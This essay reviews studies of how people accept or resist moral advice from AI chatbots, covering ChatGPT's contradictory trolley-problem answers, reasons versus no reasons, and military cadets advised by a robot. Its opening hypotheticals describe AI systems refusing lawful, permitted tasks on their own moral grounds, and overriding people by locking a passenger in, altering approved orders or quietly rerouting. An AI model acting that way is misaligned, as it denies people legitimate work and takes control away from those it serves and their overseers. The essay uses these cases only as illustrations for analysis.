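# Why people resist moral advice from AI that conflicts with their own judgement, and what perceived arbitrariness does to acceptance

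## What it means to resist a machine's moral advice

Moral advice is a recommendation about the right thing to do, which the recipient is free to ignore. People have long received it from parents, friends and priests, and now they also get it from software. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, note that people increasingly discuss personal and moral decisions with chatbots built on large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to generate text), and that many report following the advice. It is less clear what happens when the machine's view conflicts with the person's own. Psychologists, roboticists and philosophers have each studied part of that question, using different terms.

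Imagine a passenger who asks her self-driving car to take her to a horse race. The race is legal and the car is able to make the trip, but it replies that the horses suffer for other people's entertainment and that it will not drive her there. Now imagine a defence ministry that orders its logistics AI to plan the supply flights for an invasion that parliament has approved. The AI replies that the war is unjust and that it will not take part.

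### Advice, refusal and override

Both machines refuse to carry out an instruction, but they do not stop anyone from acting by other means. Either could have done less by only giving advice, or more by overriding the person, which means acting against the instruction or preventing the action altogether.

| | The car | The military AI | What the person can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Calls racing cruel, then drives to the racecourse | Calls the war unjust, then plans the flights | Everything that was possible before |
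| Refusal | Stays parked | Produces no plan | Reach the same end another way: a taxi, human planners |
| Override | Locks the doors and drives her home | Alters the orders so that no aircraft leaves | Very little, until someone regains control |

Guide dogs are a familiar illustration of the same scale. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, ranks machines by how far they may depart from an instruction. Near the bottom is a grammar checker whose corrections the writer can reject. A dog that will not step into the road when its handler says "forward" is one level higher, and a dog that pulls its handler away from an obstacle briefly takes control. Handlers have little reason to resent this because they share the dog's aim of not getting hurt, whereas the racegoer does not share the car's aim. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026), a paper on AI planning, notes more generally that moral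 frameworks may differ on when a machine should deviate from its task, a difficulty that does not arise with guide dogs.

The borders are blurry. How much freedom a refusal takes away depends on the alternatives. If the car is the only one for thirty miles, refusing to drive comes close to locking the passenger in. A refusal that the user can cancel, however, is close to advice that comes with a delay. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) would let users overrule a refusal based on ethics if they accept liability for what follows, but not a refusal that protects bystanders. Roboticists often call this human power to cancel an "override", but "overrule" is the safer word. A machine that quietly reinterprets its instruction, for example by driving the passenger to a botanical garden instead, has done more than refuse.

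### Four measures that can disagree

Whether people appear to resist advice also depends on what a researcher measures. Stated trust is how trustworthy, reliable or authoritative people say an adviser is. Change in judgement is how far the advice moves their view of what is right. Change in behaviour is how far it changes what they do, ideally with something at stake. Willingness to use the system again is separate, since someone can follow one piece of advice and not want more.

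*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports an experiment in which 189 people in Britain received advice on six everyday dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 after learning that it would sell for $300 online. A language model had written all the advice, but some participants read that it came from a man with a doctorate in philosophy. These participants rated their adviser as more reliable (57.6 against 51.1 on a 100-point scale) and, when the advice was altruistic, as more trustworthy. However, the label made no detectable difference to participants' judgements about the dilemmas. Under either label, people who read altruistic advice gave more altruistic answers than people who read selfish advice.

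Maier and colleagues found a gap between trust and behaviour. Their participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, after a live chat with a chatbot, a chat with another participant, or no chat at all. The researchers told them truthfully whether their adviser was a chatbot or a person, and promised to carry out the winner's decision. Participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy than the human adviser by nearly a full standard deviation, a large difference in this kind of research. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, but none of these differences in donations was statistically significant.

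The two experiments found different results about which adviser people trust more, and their settings probably explain much of the difference. Landes and colleagues kept the wording of the advice the same and changed only the name attached to it. In the donation study, the chatbots wrote about 525 words per conversation and the humans about 65, so the chatbots' good ratings may reflect effort as much as anything about machines. The flat donations in that study may not show resistance, because the chatbots affirmed what the person was already inclined to do in 87 per cent of conversations, and advisers of either kind almost never challenged anyone outright. When advisers named a sum, chatbots and humans named nearly the same one, around £36, so greater trust in one kind of adviser had little chance to affect how much people gave.

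*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) more directly tests how people respond to advice that conflicts with their own view. In the study, 130 younger and older adults judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which killing one person (by diverting a runaway trolley, or by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path) saves five. ChatGPT then argued against whichever answer each person gave. About 32 per cent reversed their judgement in the diversion case and 37 per cent in the footbridge case. Low confidence in the first answer and finding the question hard both predicted reversal, but general trust in AI did not. Every participant saw a counterargument, so some might have changed their minds without one. Still, the result for trust suggests that attitude surveys may be a poor way to predict who will accept AI advice.

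Studies less often measure whether people would return to an adviser. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) asked about this separately. Experts compared chatbot answers with the most popular replies on the forum site Reddit, and preferred the chatbots on effectiveness, warmth and whether they would seek such advice again. Willingness to return can also differ from the response to a particular piece of advice. The racegoer might follow her car's advice to skip the trip and then sell the car the following week, or she might ignore its advice for years but keep it because it is cheap to run.

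Differences in what is measured help explain the disagreements. A trust rating is an opinion about an adviser in general, while a judgement concerns one case, with the advice in front of the reader. Changing a judgement on a questionnaire has no practical consequences, but acting on it may take money or time, or cause a quarrel with a relative. Whether people return to the adviser depends on all of these factors and on what else is available.

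### How much weight people give to advice

People resist advice from other people too, and any claim about machines has to start from that baseline. Psychologists call the tendency to give another's advice less weight than one's own first judgement advice discounting. They usually measure it by asking for an estimate, showing the advice, and asking again:

weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) ÷ (advice − first judgement)

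Suppose someone thinks £20 is the right amount to give to charity. An adviser recommends £60, and the person settles on £30. The weight of advice is (30 − 20) ÷ (60 − 20), or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully.

People usually give another person's advice a weight of roughly 20 to 30 per cent when they revise their own judgement. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) takes that range from an earlier experiment by Harvey and Fischer. In Yaniv's own first study, 30 students dated fifteen historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal, then saw another student's estimates and could revise their own. Although he paid them for accuracy, they gave the advice an average weight of 27 per cent, and 28 of the 30 averaged below 50 per cent. The pooled average across many later experiments is higher, at around 40 per cent, but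 still below equal weighting.

Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they can call up the reasons behind their own opinion but not those behind the adviser's. This fits his finding that students who knew more discounted advice more. He also found that people give less weight to advice the further it is from their initial opinion, and he connects this with older research on persuasion. In an experiment by Bochner and Insko, a message urging people to sleep a certain number of hours a night changed their opinions less as the number fell from eight towards zero. Yaniv writes that people faced with an extreme message start to generate counterarguments or disparage its source.

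That last reaction complicates the study of machines. A person who finds a chatbot's moral view outrageous may well blame the source rather than the view, saying that chatbots know nothing about morality. Had a neighbour expressed the same view, the person would have criticised the neighbour instead.

People seem to discount AI advice as they do other advice. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension investments, found that most participants moved in the direction the AI recommended but kept considerable weight on their first judgement. All participants received AI advice, so the experiment cannot show whether a human adviser would have swayed them more. Without that comparison, a low weight of advice is not evidence of algorithm aversion, which is a preference for a human over an algorithm even when the algorithm's advice is as good or identical.

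The formula has limits that matter for moral questions. It needs numbers, and "should he push the man?" has none, so trolley studies count reversals or use rating scales. It also works properly only when the final judgement falls between the first judgement and the advice. Someone who reacts to a £60 recommendation by cutting the gift from £20 to £10 gets a weight of −0.25, and a researcher who records this as zero treats defiance as indifference. Finally, discounting advice is plainly a mistake when estimating a fact about the Suez Canal, since averaging two independent estimates tends to cancel errors. It is harder to call discounting a mistake on a moral question such as horse racing, because there is no known correct answer to check judgements against.

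### Deferring and being convinced

Two people can give advice the same weight for different reasons. Deference means adopting a view because an adviser holds it, rather than because one sees the reasons for it. Landes and colleagues give the example of a physicist who says that there are more than four phases of matter. Most listeners sensibly believe this without checking. They contrast this with a friend who points out that an expensive downhill mountain bike would be slow and uncomfortable on a flat, paved ride to work. The listener doesn't need to think the friend is an authority on bicycles, because the listener can assess the reasons directly. Most real cases involve both deference and assessing the reasons.

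Few people mind deferring to others about physics, but many philosophers find it odd to believe that eating meat is wrong solely because a priest or an ethics professor said so. They usually worry that someone who does this may have the right answer without understanding it, and does not grow as a moral agent by borrowing it. This objection is disputed. In the experiments, a high rate of acceptance is not automatically good news, since the people who accept the advice may have stopped thinking about the question.

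### Four ways to seem arbitrary

A stance seems arbitrary when it gives the impression that it could as easily have been otherwise. People use the word for at least four different faults:

- Inconsistent: ChatGPT, when researchers asked it in varying words whether to sacrifice one person to save five, sometimes advised for it and sometimes against, as Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) recount in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*.
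- Unexplained: Rini (2017), in *Raising good robots*, imagines machines that protect sofas as carefully as humans protect babies, for reasons that no human can follow.
- Badly justified: a chatbot that Landes and colleagues had set up to be useless met a question about idle teammates with a recommendation of daily interpretive dance.
- Chosen without standing: a few engineers at a car company decide that racing is wrong, and no passenger or legislature has any say in it.

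The last of these is a lack of legitimacy. People see a decision-maker as legitimate when they believe it has the right to decide, even if they dislike the decision. Legitimacy can still be missing after the other three are fixed. A car company could apply its racing rule to every customer alike and publish a careful argument for it, and passengers could still question its right to set the rule. Conversely, people sometimes obey a poorly argued law because they believe parliament had the right to pass it.

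The impression of arbitrariness is what matters here, and a stance can be arbitrary without seeming so. Each participant in the experiment by Krügel and colleagues read only one answer from the chatbot, either for the sacrifice or against it, so nothing they read showed them that rewording the question might have produced the opposite answer.

### Five explanations of the same refusal to listen

The racegoer's fury at her car has at least five possible explanations, and each makes a different prediction about what would calm her down.

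If the passenger distrusts machines, the same words would bother her less coming from a human driver. This is called algorithm aversion, and Krügel and colleagues describe the earlier evidence for it as mixed, with some experiments finding it, some finding a preference for algorithms, and some finding neither. If she dislikes the content of the advice, she would object just as much to a human driver, but she would find it reasonable for a car to refuse to take her somewhere she also disapproved of.

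Another possible explanation is cost. She may have paid for her ticket, and might not mind the same refusal on a day when she had nothing planned. She may also object to losing her freedom. Psychologists use the term reactance for the urge to restore a freedom that someone seems to be taking away, often by doing the opposite of what they ask. If reactance explains her resistance, she would tolerate a lecture on the way to the racecourse, but a locked door would make her want to go even more.

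The remaining possibility is that she objects because the refusal seems arbitrary. In that case she could accept the same refusal from the same car, even though her ticket would still be wasted, if she knew that the rule applied to everyone, understood the reason for it, and agreed that whoever made the rule had the right to make it.

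## Advisers that argued for both sides

An adviser that argues for opposite answers to the same question is plainly arbitrary, and ChatGPT did this in its first weeks. In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) collected its contradictory answers to one dilemma and showed them to people who were about to judge that dilemma themselves.

### Three answers for and three against

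On 14 December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers asked it questions such as "Would it be right to sacrifice one person to save five others?" They reset the conversation before each question so that no answer could depend on an earlier one. ChatGPT argued for the sacrifice in some replies and against it in others, and the researchers kept three of each. These replies show that ChatGPT contradicted itself, but the researchers did not estimate how often it argued for each side.

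A week later the team recruited 1,851 US residents online and paid them $1.25 each for about five minutes. Each participant read one of the two trolley cases, diversion or footbridge, and a screenshot of one of the six replies, then said whether sacrificing the one person was the right thing to do. For some participants the screenshot named ChatGPT, which the researchers introduced as a chatbot that "uses deep learning to talk like a human". For others the researchers removed every reference to ChatGPT and attributed the same words to a moral adviser. The questions to ChatGPT had been about sacrifice in general, and the researchers used the same six replies for both cases.

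The effect on the footbridge case was large. Most people think it is wrong to push the man, but a majority approved of pushing him after reading advice to do so. Krügel and colleagues give the percentages in their follow-up, for which they reran the case with new participants in May 2023.

| Experiment and named adviser | Approved of pushing after advice to push | Approved after advice not to push | Difference |
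|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, ChatGPT | 63% | 25% | 38 points |
| 2022, supposed human adviser | 72% | 17% | 55 points |
| 2023, ChatGPT | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| 2023, supposed human adviser | 75% | 18% | 57 points |

The 2023 rows cover only participants who read advice with an argument attached, because the follow-up was mainly about whether the argument matters. In the 2022 experiment, the advice also shifted judgements about diverting the trolley, and who the advice was attributed to made no visible difference to those judgements.

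The researchers conclude that knowing the adviser was a chatbot did not protect people from its influence, and that the influence was almost the same under either name. The results support the first conclusion better than the second. In the footbridge dilemma, advice attributed to ChatGPT had a smaller effect in both experiments. In 2022 the difference (38 points against 55) just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054), and in 2023 the team found no significant difference between the advisers. These results are consistent with people giving somewhat less weight to advice from a machine, but not with a general refusal to listen to machines.

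The percentages cover only the 767 of 1,851 participants (41 per cent) who could say afterwards both who had advised them and what the advice was. The team had registered this exclusion rule in advance. People who skimmed the page presumably absorbed less of the advice, so the effect on a typical reader could be smaller.

### Most people thought they had decided alone

After giving their judgement, 80 per cent of participants said they would have judged the same way without the advice. That figure proves little by itself, because many of them may have been right. Someone who already thought it wrong to push the man, and was advised not to, would have said so even without the advice.

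Better evidence comes from what participants would have answered without advice, which the researchers worked out from each participant's own account. Each participant was randomly assigned one side's advice, so if people could recognise its influence and discount it, these reconstructed answers should have been about the same whichever side the advice took. They still leaned towards the advice in both dilemmas, whether it was attributed to a chatbot or a person. The lean shrank noticeably only in the footbridge dilemma with a supposedly human adviser. People may find it easier to admit that a person has swayed them than that a chatbot has, though this one result is weak evidence for that.

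Participants were more likely to suspect that the advice had influenced others than that it had influenced them. Only 67 per cent thought the other participants would have judged the same way without advice, and 79 per cent considered themselves more ethical than the others.

People's explanations for accepting or resisting a machine's advice depend on their noticing that it affected them. If they believe the judgement was their own all along, they have no reason to ask whether the adviser should have influenced it.

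### What the participants did not know

Participants in the 2022 experiment did not give a judgement before reading the advice, so the results don't show which participants disagreed with ChatGPT and gave way, and which had no firm view and accepted the first argument they read. Only those who disagreed had any resistance to overcome. Weight of advice also cannot be calculated without an initial judgement.

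The more serious limit is that each participant read only one reply, so the inconsistency stayed hidden. The experiment shows that people will follow advice that is in fact arbitrary, but not how they respond to advice that seems arbitrary to them. The preprint, *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023), mentions earlier evidence that people become careful about an algorithm once they have seen it err, but adds that we should probably not count on users to discover ChatGPT's inconsistency through repeated use. The published version suggests that users ask the chatbot for alternative arguments, which would at least let them find out how readily it supplies such arguments.

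The same team also tested an adviser with a more visible fault, an algorithm whose advice was based on the decisions of convicted criminals (Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel, 2023, seminar slides). It influenced people about as much as an impartial human adviser did, which suggests that a disreputable source alone may not put people off. But advice from such a source can still be consistent, and people who overlook that fault might still object to inconsistent advice.

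ChatGPT's advice does not influence every decision, either. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, ran two studies with 1,925 people and found that it influenced decisions much as expert advice did. But it had no effect when it recommended taking a small reward immediately, and decisions based on negative emotions were harder to shift. The finding about emotions is in tension with the footbridge results, since pushing a man to his death is the textbook example of a repellent act. People with a strong fear of being wrong were more open to influence from both experts and ChatGPT, and their trust in AI did not explain this.

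### Newer models and the wording of the question

Krügel and colleagues report in their follow-up that ChatGPT soon began to recognise the trolley problem reliably and stopped advising for or against the sacrifice. They had expected this in 2023, when they warned that a company can easily train a chatbot to recognise a famous thought experiment, but that everyday dilemmas are varied and subtle. Later tests support this warning.

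Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, asked several models to advise on realistic dilemmas or to decide them as a person would. They compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas, including whether to permit medically assisted suicide and whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). The models showed more omission bias (a preference for doing nothing) than the people did. They also tended to answer "no" whichever way the question was put.

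404 Media, a technology news site, illustrates the second tendency with a person on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model could be asked whether the person should leave the call to help, or whether they should stay on the call rather than help. If it answers "no" to both questions, it has advised the person both to stay and to leave.

Of the two biases, only the lean towards "no" makes a model inconsistent, because its advice then depends on how the user happened to phrase the question. An adviser that always prefers inaction has a stance, perhaps a poor one, that a user could learn to expect. People's answers in the study also changed somewhat with wording, but much less, and they showed no lean towards "no". The researchers found the same two biases in the models when they used real disputes from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to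 judge their behaviour. The models may not all share the lean towards "no", since Cheung, Maier and Lieder made an exception for GPT-4o in their preprint.

The biases probably come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 and found both biases in the version its developer had tuned for chat, but not in the version before tuning. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from efforts to make the model behave as the company and its users thought a good chatbot should. If so, the biases are arbitrary, and nobody chose them. Maier also said that the study did not examine how people react to the advice.

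Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers, though the labels should make no difference. They conclude that earlier claims about which moral views these models hold do not stand up.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen, 2026) reports 129,156 judgements by four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on dilemmas rewritten in ways that kept the underlying conflict the same. For 37.9 per cent of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after superficial changes but flipped when the story was told from a different point of view. A sensible friend might also judge a quarrel differently on hearing it from one of the parties instead of an onlooker, because the teller's position is relevant information.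 The flips were most common in morally ambiguous cases, where people are also most likely to want advice. Van Nuenen points out that the verdict may then depend on how well people present their case and not on its merits.

These tests cover models from 2024 and early 2025, and later models may do better or worse. Even if nothing has improved, most users would never notice the problem, because they ask once, in their own words, and get one confident answer. They would most likely discover it by comparing answers with someone else. For example, two sisters arguing over their father's care might each describe the dispute to the same chatbot, each be told that she is right, and then compare screenshots.

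### People who had already given an answer

The counterargument study by Tamura and colleagues recorded participants' initial judgements, which the 2022 research lacked. Participants in Japan rated each sacrifice on a six-point scale from definitely inappropriate to definitely appropriate. Later, the experimenter reminded them of their answer and played a video of ChatGPT producing an argument against it from five perspectives. They read the argument aloud and rated the sacrifice again. About a third reversed their judgement, so most people stayed on the same side despite a direct and organised argument against their view.

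People counted as reversing their judgement only if they crossed the middle of the scale. Someone who moved from "definitely appropriate" to "somewhat appropriate" counted as holding firm, while someone who moved one step from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate" counted as reversing. The figure of a third therefore leaves out people whose view weakened but stayed on the same side, and includes some who barely moved.

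This result is closer than it first appears to that of the 2022 American experiment, in which ChatGPT's advice led a majority to favour pushing. Before the counterargument, 27 per cent of the Japanese participants thought that pushing the man was appropriate. Overall, 37 per cent reversed their judgement in this case. If the same share of the remaining 73 per cent changed their minds after an argument for pushing, about 54 per cent would then approve, not far below the 63 per cent in the American experiment. There would be a majority for pushing even though nearly two out of three of its original opponents had kept their view.

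The same starting figure suggests that ChatGPT's advice against pushing did very little in 2022. After reading it, 25 per cent of the Americans approved of pushing, about as many as one would expect if they had read no advice. Nearly all of the effect would then have come from the advice to push. This estimate is rough because it assumes that people reversed equally often in both directions, and it combines two countries, two versions of ChatGPT and two ways of asking the question.

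Older participants seemed easier to persuade. In the diversion case, 39 per cent of them reversed their judgement, compared with 23 per cent of younger participants. In the footbridge case, the figures were 41 and 32 per cent. The age difference in reversals was not statistically significant across the two cases combined, but older adults shifted their ratings significantly further in the diversion case. Older adults who reversed their judgement in the footbridge case scored lower on nearly all the cognitive tests than those who did not. Tamura and colleagues suggest that these participants relied on the chatbot for some of their thinking, which would mean they were deferring to it more than being convinced. Unfamiliarity could also explain the age difference, since 84 per cent of the younger adults had used this kind of chatbot before, compared with 12 per cent of the older adults.

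In this study too, the researchers had prepared an argument for and an argument against each sacrifice, so the adviser could argue either side. Participants learned this only in the debriefing, when the researchers explained that the AI had not determined that anyone was wrong. If the researchers had then asked for a third rating, some of those who had reversed might well have gone back to their first answer, knowing that ChatGPT would have opposed them whatever they said.

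### Cadets who heard both recommendations

In one study, the participants did hear the same adviser recommend different things. Tossell and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, followed 62 US military cadets through a three-month course in which they worked in a simulated command centre. Each cadet had an assistant that helped to gather intelligence, check targets and analyse threats. The assistant was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 of the cadets and a human for the other 21.

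At the end of the course, each cadet considered an imaginary war and chose among five ways of dividing its deaths between soldiers and civilians. At one end of the scale, all the soldiers died and all the civilians lived, for a total of about six million deaths. At the other end, all the civilians died and all the soldiers lived, for a total of about four million. The other three options were compromises. A scale like this can show that a cadet was partly persuaded, which a yes-or-no question about a footbridge would miss.

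The cadets chose three times, first on their own. Their robot assistant then gave them a written recommendation to minimise total deaths, which favoured sacrificing the civilians, and they chose again. Finally, the same robot recommended minimising civilian deaths, even though more soldiers would die, and they made their last choice. Tossell and colleagues label the first recommendation utilitarian and the second deontological. The labels are loose, since both recommendations were about who would die and neither appealed to a rule against killing. Both times the robot only gave advice, which was easier to ignore than a refusal to take part would have been.

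Most cadets began near the civilian-protecting end of the five-point scale, with a median choice of 2. After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 changed their answer, and the median rose to 3. The recommendation pointed to 5, so the typical choice moved about a third of the way. That is close to the weight people usually give to advice on factual questions, though the comparison is loose because the options are not evenly spaced. Of the 41 cadets advised by the robot, 20 changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 advised by the human. Those shares are almost identical, but each cadet in the human group counts for nearly five percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of moderate size.

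Most of this shift disappeared after the second recommendation. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer, 28 changed it again, and 16 went back to their original one. Every cadet who moved at this stage moved towards saving civilians. Tossell and colleagues call this a "moral rebound", in which people comply at first and then reassert their own values when they get the chance.

Some of the cadets' explanations fit that account. One wrote of the final choice, "This was my original answer." Across the whole group, the share who cited protecting civilians as a reason rose from 33 per cent after the first recommendation to 57 per cent after the second.

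A simpler reading is that the cadets followed whichever recommendation came last. The second recommendation pointed back towards most cadets' original position, so reasserting their values and obeying the adviser would have produced nearly the same choices. If they had only reasserted their values, they should have returned to their original answers, but 19 cadets ended up more protective of civilians than they had been at the start, and only one ended up less so. The researchers describe nearly half of the cadets who initially moved as having adopted a lasting change, and almost all of that change was in the direction of the second recommendation. Giving another group the recommendations in the opposite order would have helped to separate the explanations, as would giving a group only the first recommendation and then time to think again.

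### What the cadets objected to

About half of the cadets with a robot adviser defended civilians after the first recommendation, and many argued that soldiers, unlike civilians, had signed up to fight. Others gave way only in part, including one who took "the next best option" because letting only civilians die "would make me a monster". These objections were to the content of the advice, and cadets with a human adviser raised them too.

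Cadets expressed their distrust differently depending on whether the adviser was a robot or a human. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," and another complained that the robot was a program that "does not know moral correctness". Nobody with a human adviser questioned whether the adviser was capable of moral reasoning. One of them wrote, "He's an idiot," and another could not remember who the adviser was.

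The robot persuaded the same share of cadets as the human did, so the comments about the robot are weaker evidence of algorithm aversion than they seem on their own. Distrust of computers may have been the easiest way to explain a disagreement about killing civilians, much as people in Yaniv's account disparage the source of an extreme message.

It is less clear how the cadets viewed the assistant's reversal. Mentions of trust in the assistant fell from 18 per cent to 9 per cent after the second recommendation, or from about 11 cadets to 6. The reversal may have damaged its credibility, but the category included expressions of distrust as well as trust, and the second recommendation suited most cadets better, so they had less need to discuss the assistant. None of the comments that Tossell and colleagues quote accuses the assistant of contradicting itself.

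The cadets may not have seen a contradiction, because each recommendation came with a stated goal, fewest deaths in the first case and fewest civilian deaths in the second. A staff officer who gives the best plan for each of two goals has not changed his mind, and a commander would probably find the briefing useful. ChatGPT in 2022, however, gave opposite answers about what was right, with nothing to explain the difference.

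An experiment could test the effect of visible inconsistency directly. One group would read a single reply, as in 2022. A second would read two opposing replies from the same chatbot, and a third would read the same two replies attributed to different chatbots. The third group is necessary because reading arguments on both sides could weaken the effect of either reply, even for readers who had no complaint about the adviser. If people gave the advice less weight when one chatbot contradicted itself than when two chatbots disagreed, the inconsistency itself would be the reason.

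## Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

Advice can seem arbitrary when it comes with no reason or a ridiculous one. Anyone can see these faults, whereas most users will never catch a chatbot contradicting itself. They are also easier to study than inconsistency, because a researcher can keep the recommendation fixed and change only the argument. Two teams did this independently, one with the footbridge dilemma and the other with everyday dilemmas such as selling a laptop. Both found that people followed recommendations without reasons about as readily as those with reasons.

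### Advice with the argument removed

In their May 2023 rerun of the footbridge case, Krügel and colleagues gave some of the 1,269 participants a recommendation with a short argument and others only the recommendation. The adviser was again either ChatGPT or a supposed human.

When ChatGPT gave an argument, 70 per cent of participants advised to push approved of pushing, compared with 27 per cent of those advised not to, a difference of 43 percentage points. Without an argument, the figures were 77 and 23 per cent, a difference of 54 points. Arguments may even have made ChatGPT's advice less persuasive, but the 11-point gap could be chance, since each group would have had only about 160 participants if they were spread evenly over the eight combinations of adviser, recommendation and argument. Arguments did not make the human adviser more persuasive either.

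These results count against two natural explanations of why people follow a chatbot's moral advice: that they see the chatbot as an authority, and that they find its arguments plausible. Krügel and colleagues suggest a third, that advice offers an escape. Someone considering the footbridge dilemma has to approve of either killing one man or letting five people die, and a recommendation from anyone spares them the choice. The 2025 preprint calls this a "cheap way to escape" from the dilemma. The journal version, *Justification optional* (2026), is more cautious, proposing only that advice "might offer users an easy way to escape".

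The caution is sensible, because the researchers reach this explanation mainly by ruling out others, and some alternatives remain. Participants may have taken the recommendation as a hint about what most people think or what the researchers expected. If people follow advice mainly to escape the decision, advice should work best on those who find the decision hard. The Japanese counterargument study did find more reversals among such people, but they would probably also be the easiest to convince with a good argument.

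### An adviser with a bad record

Landes and colleagues chose dilemmas that people might really take to a chatbot, rather than ones hardly anyone will face, such as whether to push a stranger off a bridge. In one, the choice is whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 or to a stranger for $300.

Their first experiment attributed advice to either a chatbot or a philosopher. It found that people can dislike advice and still be open to its influence. Participants rated the quality of the altruistic advice at 79 out of 100 and the selfish advice at only 39. Even so, those who read the selfish advice gave answers roughly 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than those who read the altruistic advice. Because no group went without advice, the altruistic advice could have produced some or all of this difference.

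In the second experiment, 490 people gave a judgement both before and after the advice, so the researchers could see which way each person moved. In between, participants tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI, supposedly to help the researchers improve it. They asked it about two everyday problems of their own choosing and then read its advice on a third. AdviceAI was really GPT-4o with hidden instructions to give some participants useful advice and others advice that only looked useful, such as the interpretive dance for idle teammates. Participants rated the quality of the useful version at 38 and the useless one at −33, on a scale from −50 to 50.

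AdviceAI then gave everyone a fluent, relevant paragraph of either selfish or altruistic advice about the laptop or a used car. The wording did not depend on how good the earlier advice had been. The researchers' statistical model implies that selfish advice moved judgements about 18 points towards the selfish option, whether AdviceAI's record was good or bad. Altruistic advice moved them about 6 points the other way after a good record and 11 after a bad one, a difference that could be due to chance.

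The useless version's quality rating also rose from −33 to about 1 after a single decent answer, although the useful version still scored 30. People had clearly not forgotten the dance sessions, but they did not hold them against the next piece of advice. A user who has seen a chatbot produce nonsense may therefore still follow its next answer if that answer looks sensible.

Landes and colleagues saw that this result did not show whether people were weighing the reasons in the advice. Readers could have found the argument convincing, or they could have taken a competent paragraph as a sign that the recommendation was sound. The researchers used the third experiment to try to separate these possibilities.

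### Sentient laptops

This time 663 people tried the useful version of AdviceAI. It then recommended the selfish option to all of them, and only the justification varied.

- The good reasons were that an extra $100 could pay for future upgrades or education, and that the uncle would probably understand.
- The version without reasons recommended selling for more money and then neutrally restated the facts, so that the text was about as long.
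- The absurd version warned that "laptops are known to become sentient and might feel underappreciated" at the lower price. It also mentioned alien observers and fortune-telling squirrels.

The recommendation without reasons moved judgements 6.9 points towards the selfish option. Adding good reasons had no detectable further effect. The average shift across both groups was 8.4 points, so the shift with good reasons was about 10 points if the groups were equal in size. With about 220 people per group, a 3-point difference could easily be chance, but the experiment could also have missed a small real benefit.

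The absurd reasons pushed people 6.9 points in the opposite direction, towards keeping the promise to the uncle. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this reversal when they registered the study, and they ask readers to treat it cautiously.

Nobody in the experiment judged the dilemma twice without advice, so it is also unclear how far opinions would have drifted anyway. Suppose that thinking about the uncle a second time makes people 7 points more altruistic. The absurd advice would then have had no effect, and the bare recommendation would have had twice its apparent effect. The gap of about 14 points between these two groups is more reliable, because the researchers assigned people to them at random. Absurd reasons clearly did worse than no reasons, but they may not have made people defiant.

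Participants rated AdviceAI as more trustworthy when it gave good reasons than when it gave none, and they more often said that the reasons had made them rethink their answer. Yet advice without reasons shifted judgements about as much. Participants in all three groups were about equally inclined to say that they would have given the same answer regardless of the advice. Like the participants in the footbridge experiments, they were poor at judging what had influenced them.

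### One ninth of the way

The third experiment recorded numerical judgements before and after the advice, so it allows a rough calculation of the weight of advice. On the scale, −50 meant that the seller should certainly take the selfish option, and 50 that the seller should certainly take the altruistic one. The two groups that read good reasons or none started at an average of 25.3 and ended at 16.9. If the advice stood for the selfish end of the scale, then

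weight of advice = (16.9 − 25.3) ÷ (−50 − 25.3) = −8.4 ÷ −75.3 ≈ 0.11

On average, people moved about 11 per cent of the way towards the advice, less than the 20 to 30 per cent that people typically move towards another person's opinion on a factual question.

Treating the advice as a −50 is an assumption, however, because AdviceAI recommended an option, not a position on the slider. A reader might have understood it to mean that selling for more was slightly better, say −20, and the weight would then be 8.4 ÷ 45.3, or about 0.19. The average also doesn't show how people differed. Everyone might have moved a ninth of the way, or about one person in nine might have adopted the advice completely while the rest ignored it.

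The group given absurd advice moved 6.9 points away from it, so the advice has a negative weight, about −0.09 if that group also started near 25.

Advice given with good reasons or none moved people towards the machine's view, but their average answer was still on the uncle's side. Whether the advice worked therefore depends on whether we look at the change or the final answers. People probably often respond to human advice this way too, moving towards a view while still disagreeing with it.

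### Advice that "seems good enough"

Landes and colleagues conclude that people decide whether to defer to moral advice one answer at a time. On their account, a reader checks whether an answer contains anything obviously wrong. If it does not, the recommendation itself carries some weight, and the quality of the argument hardly matters. They call this a "seems good enough" heuristic (a mental shortcut) and compare it to how people use a chatbot to write code or a tedious email. The user glances over the result to make sure it will not backfire, without judging whether it is any good.

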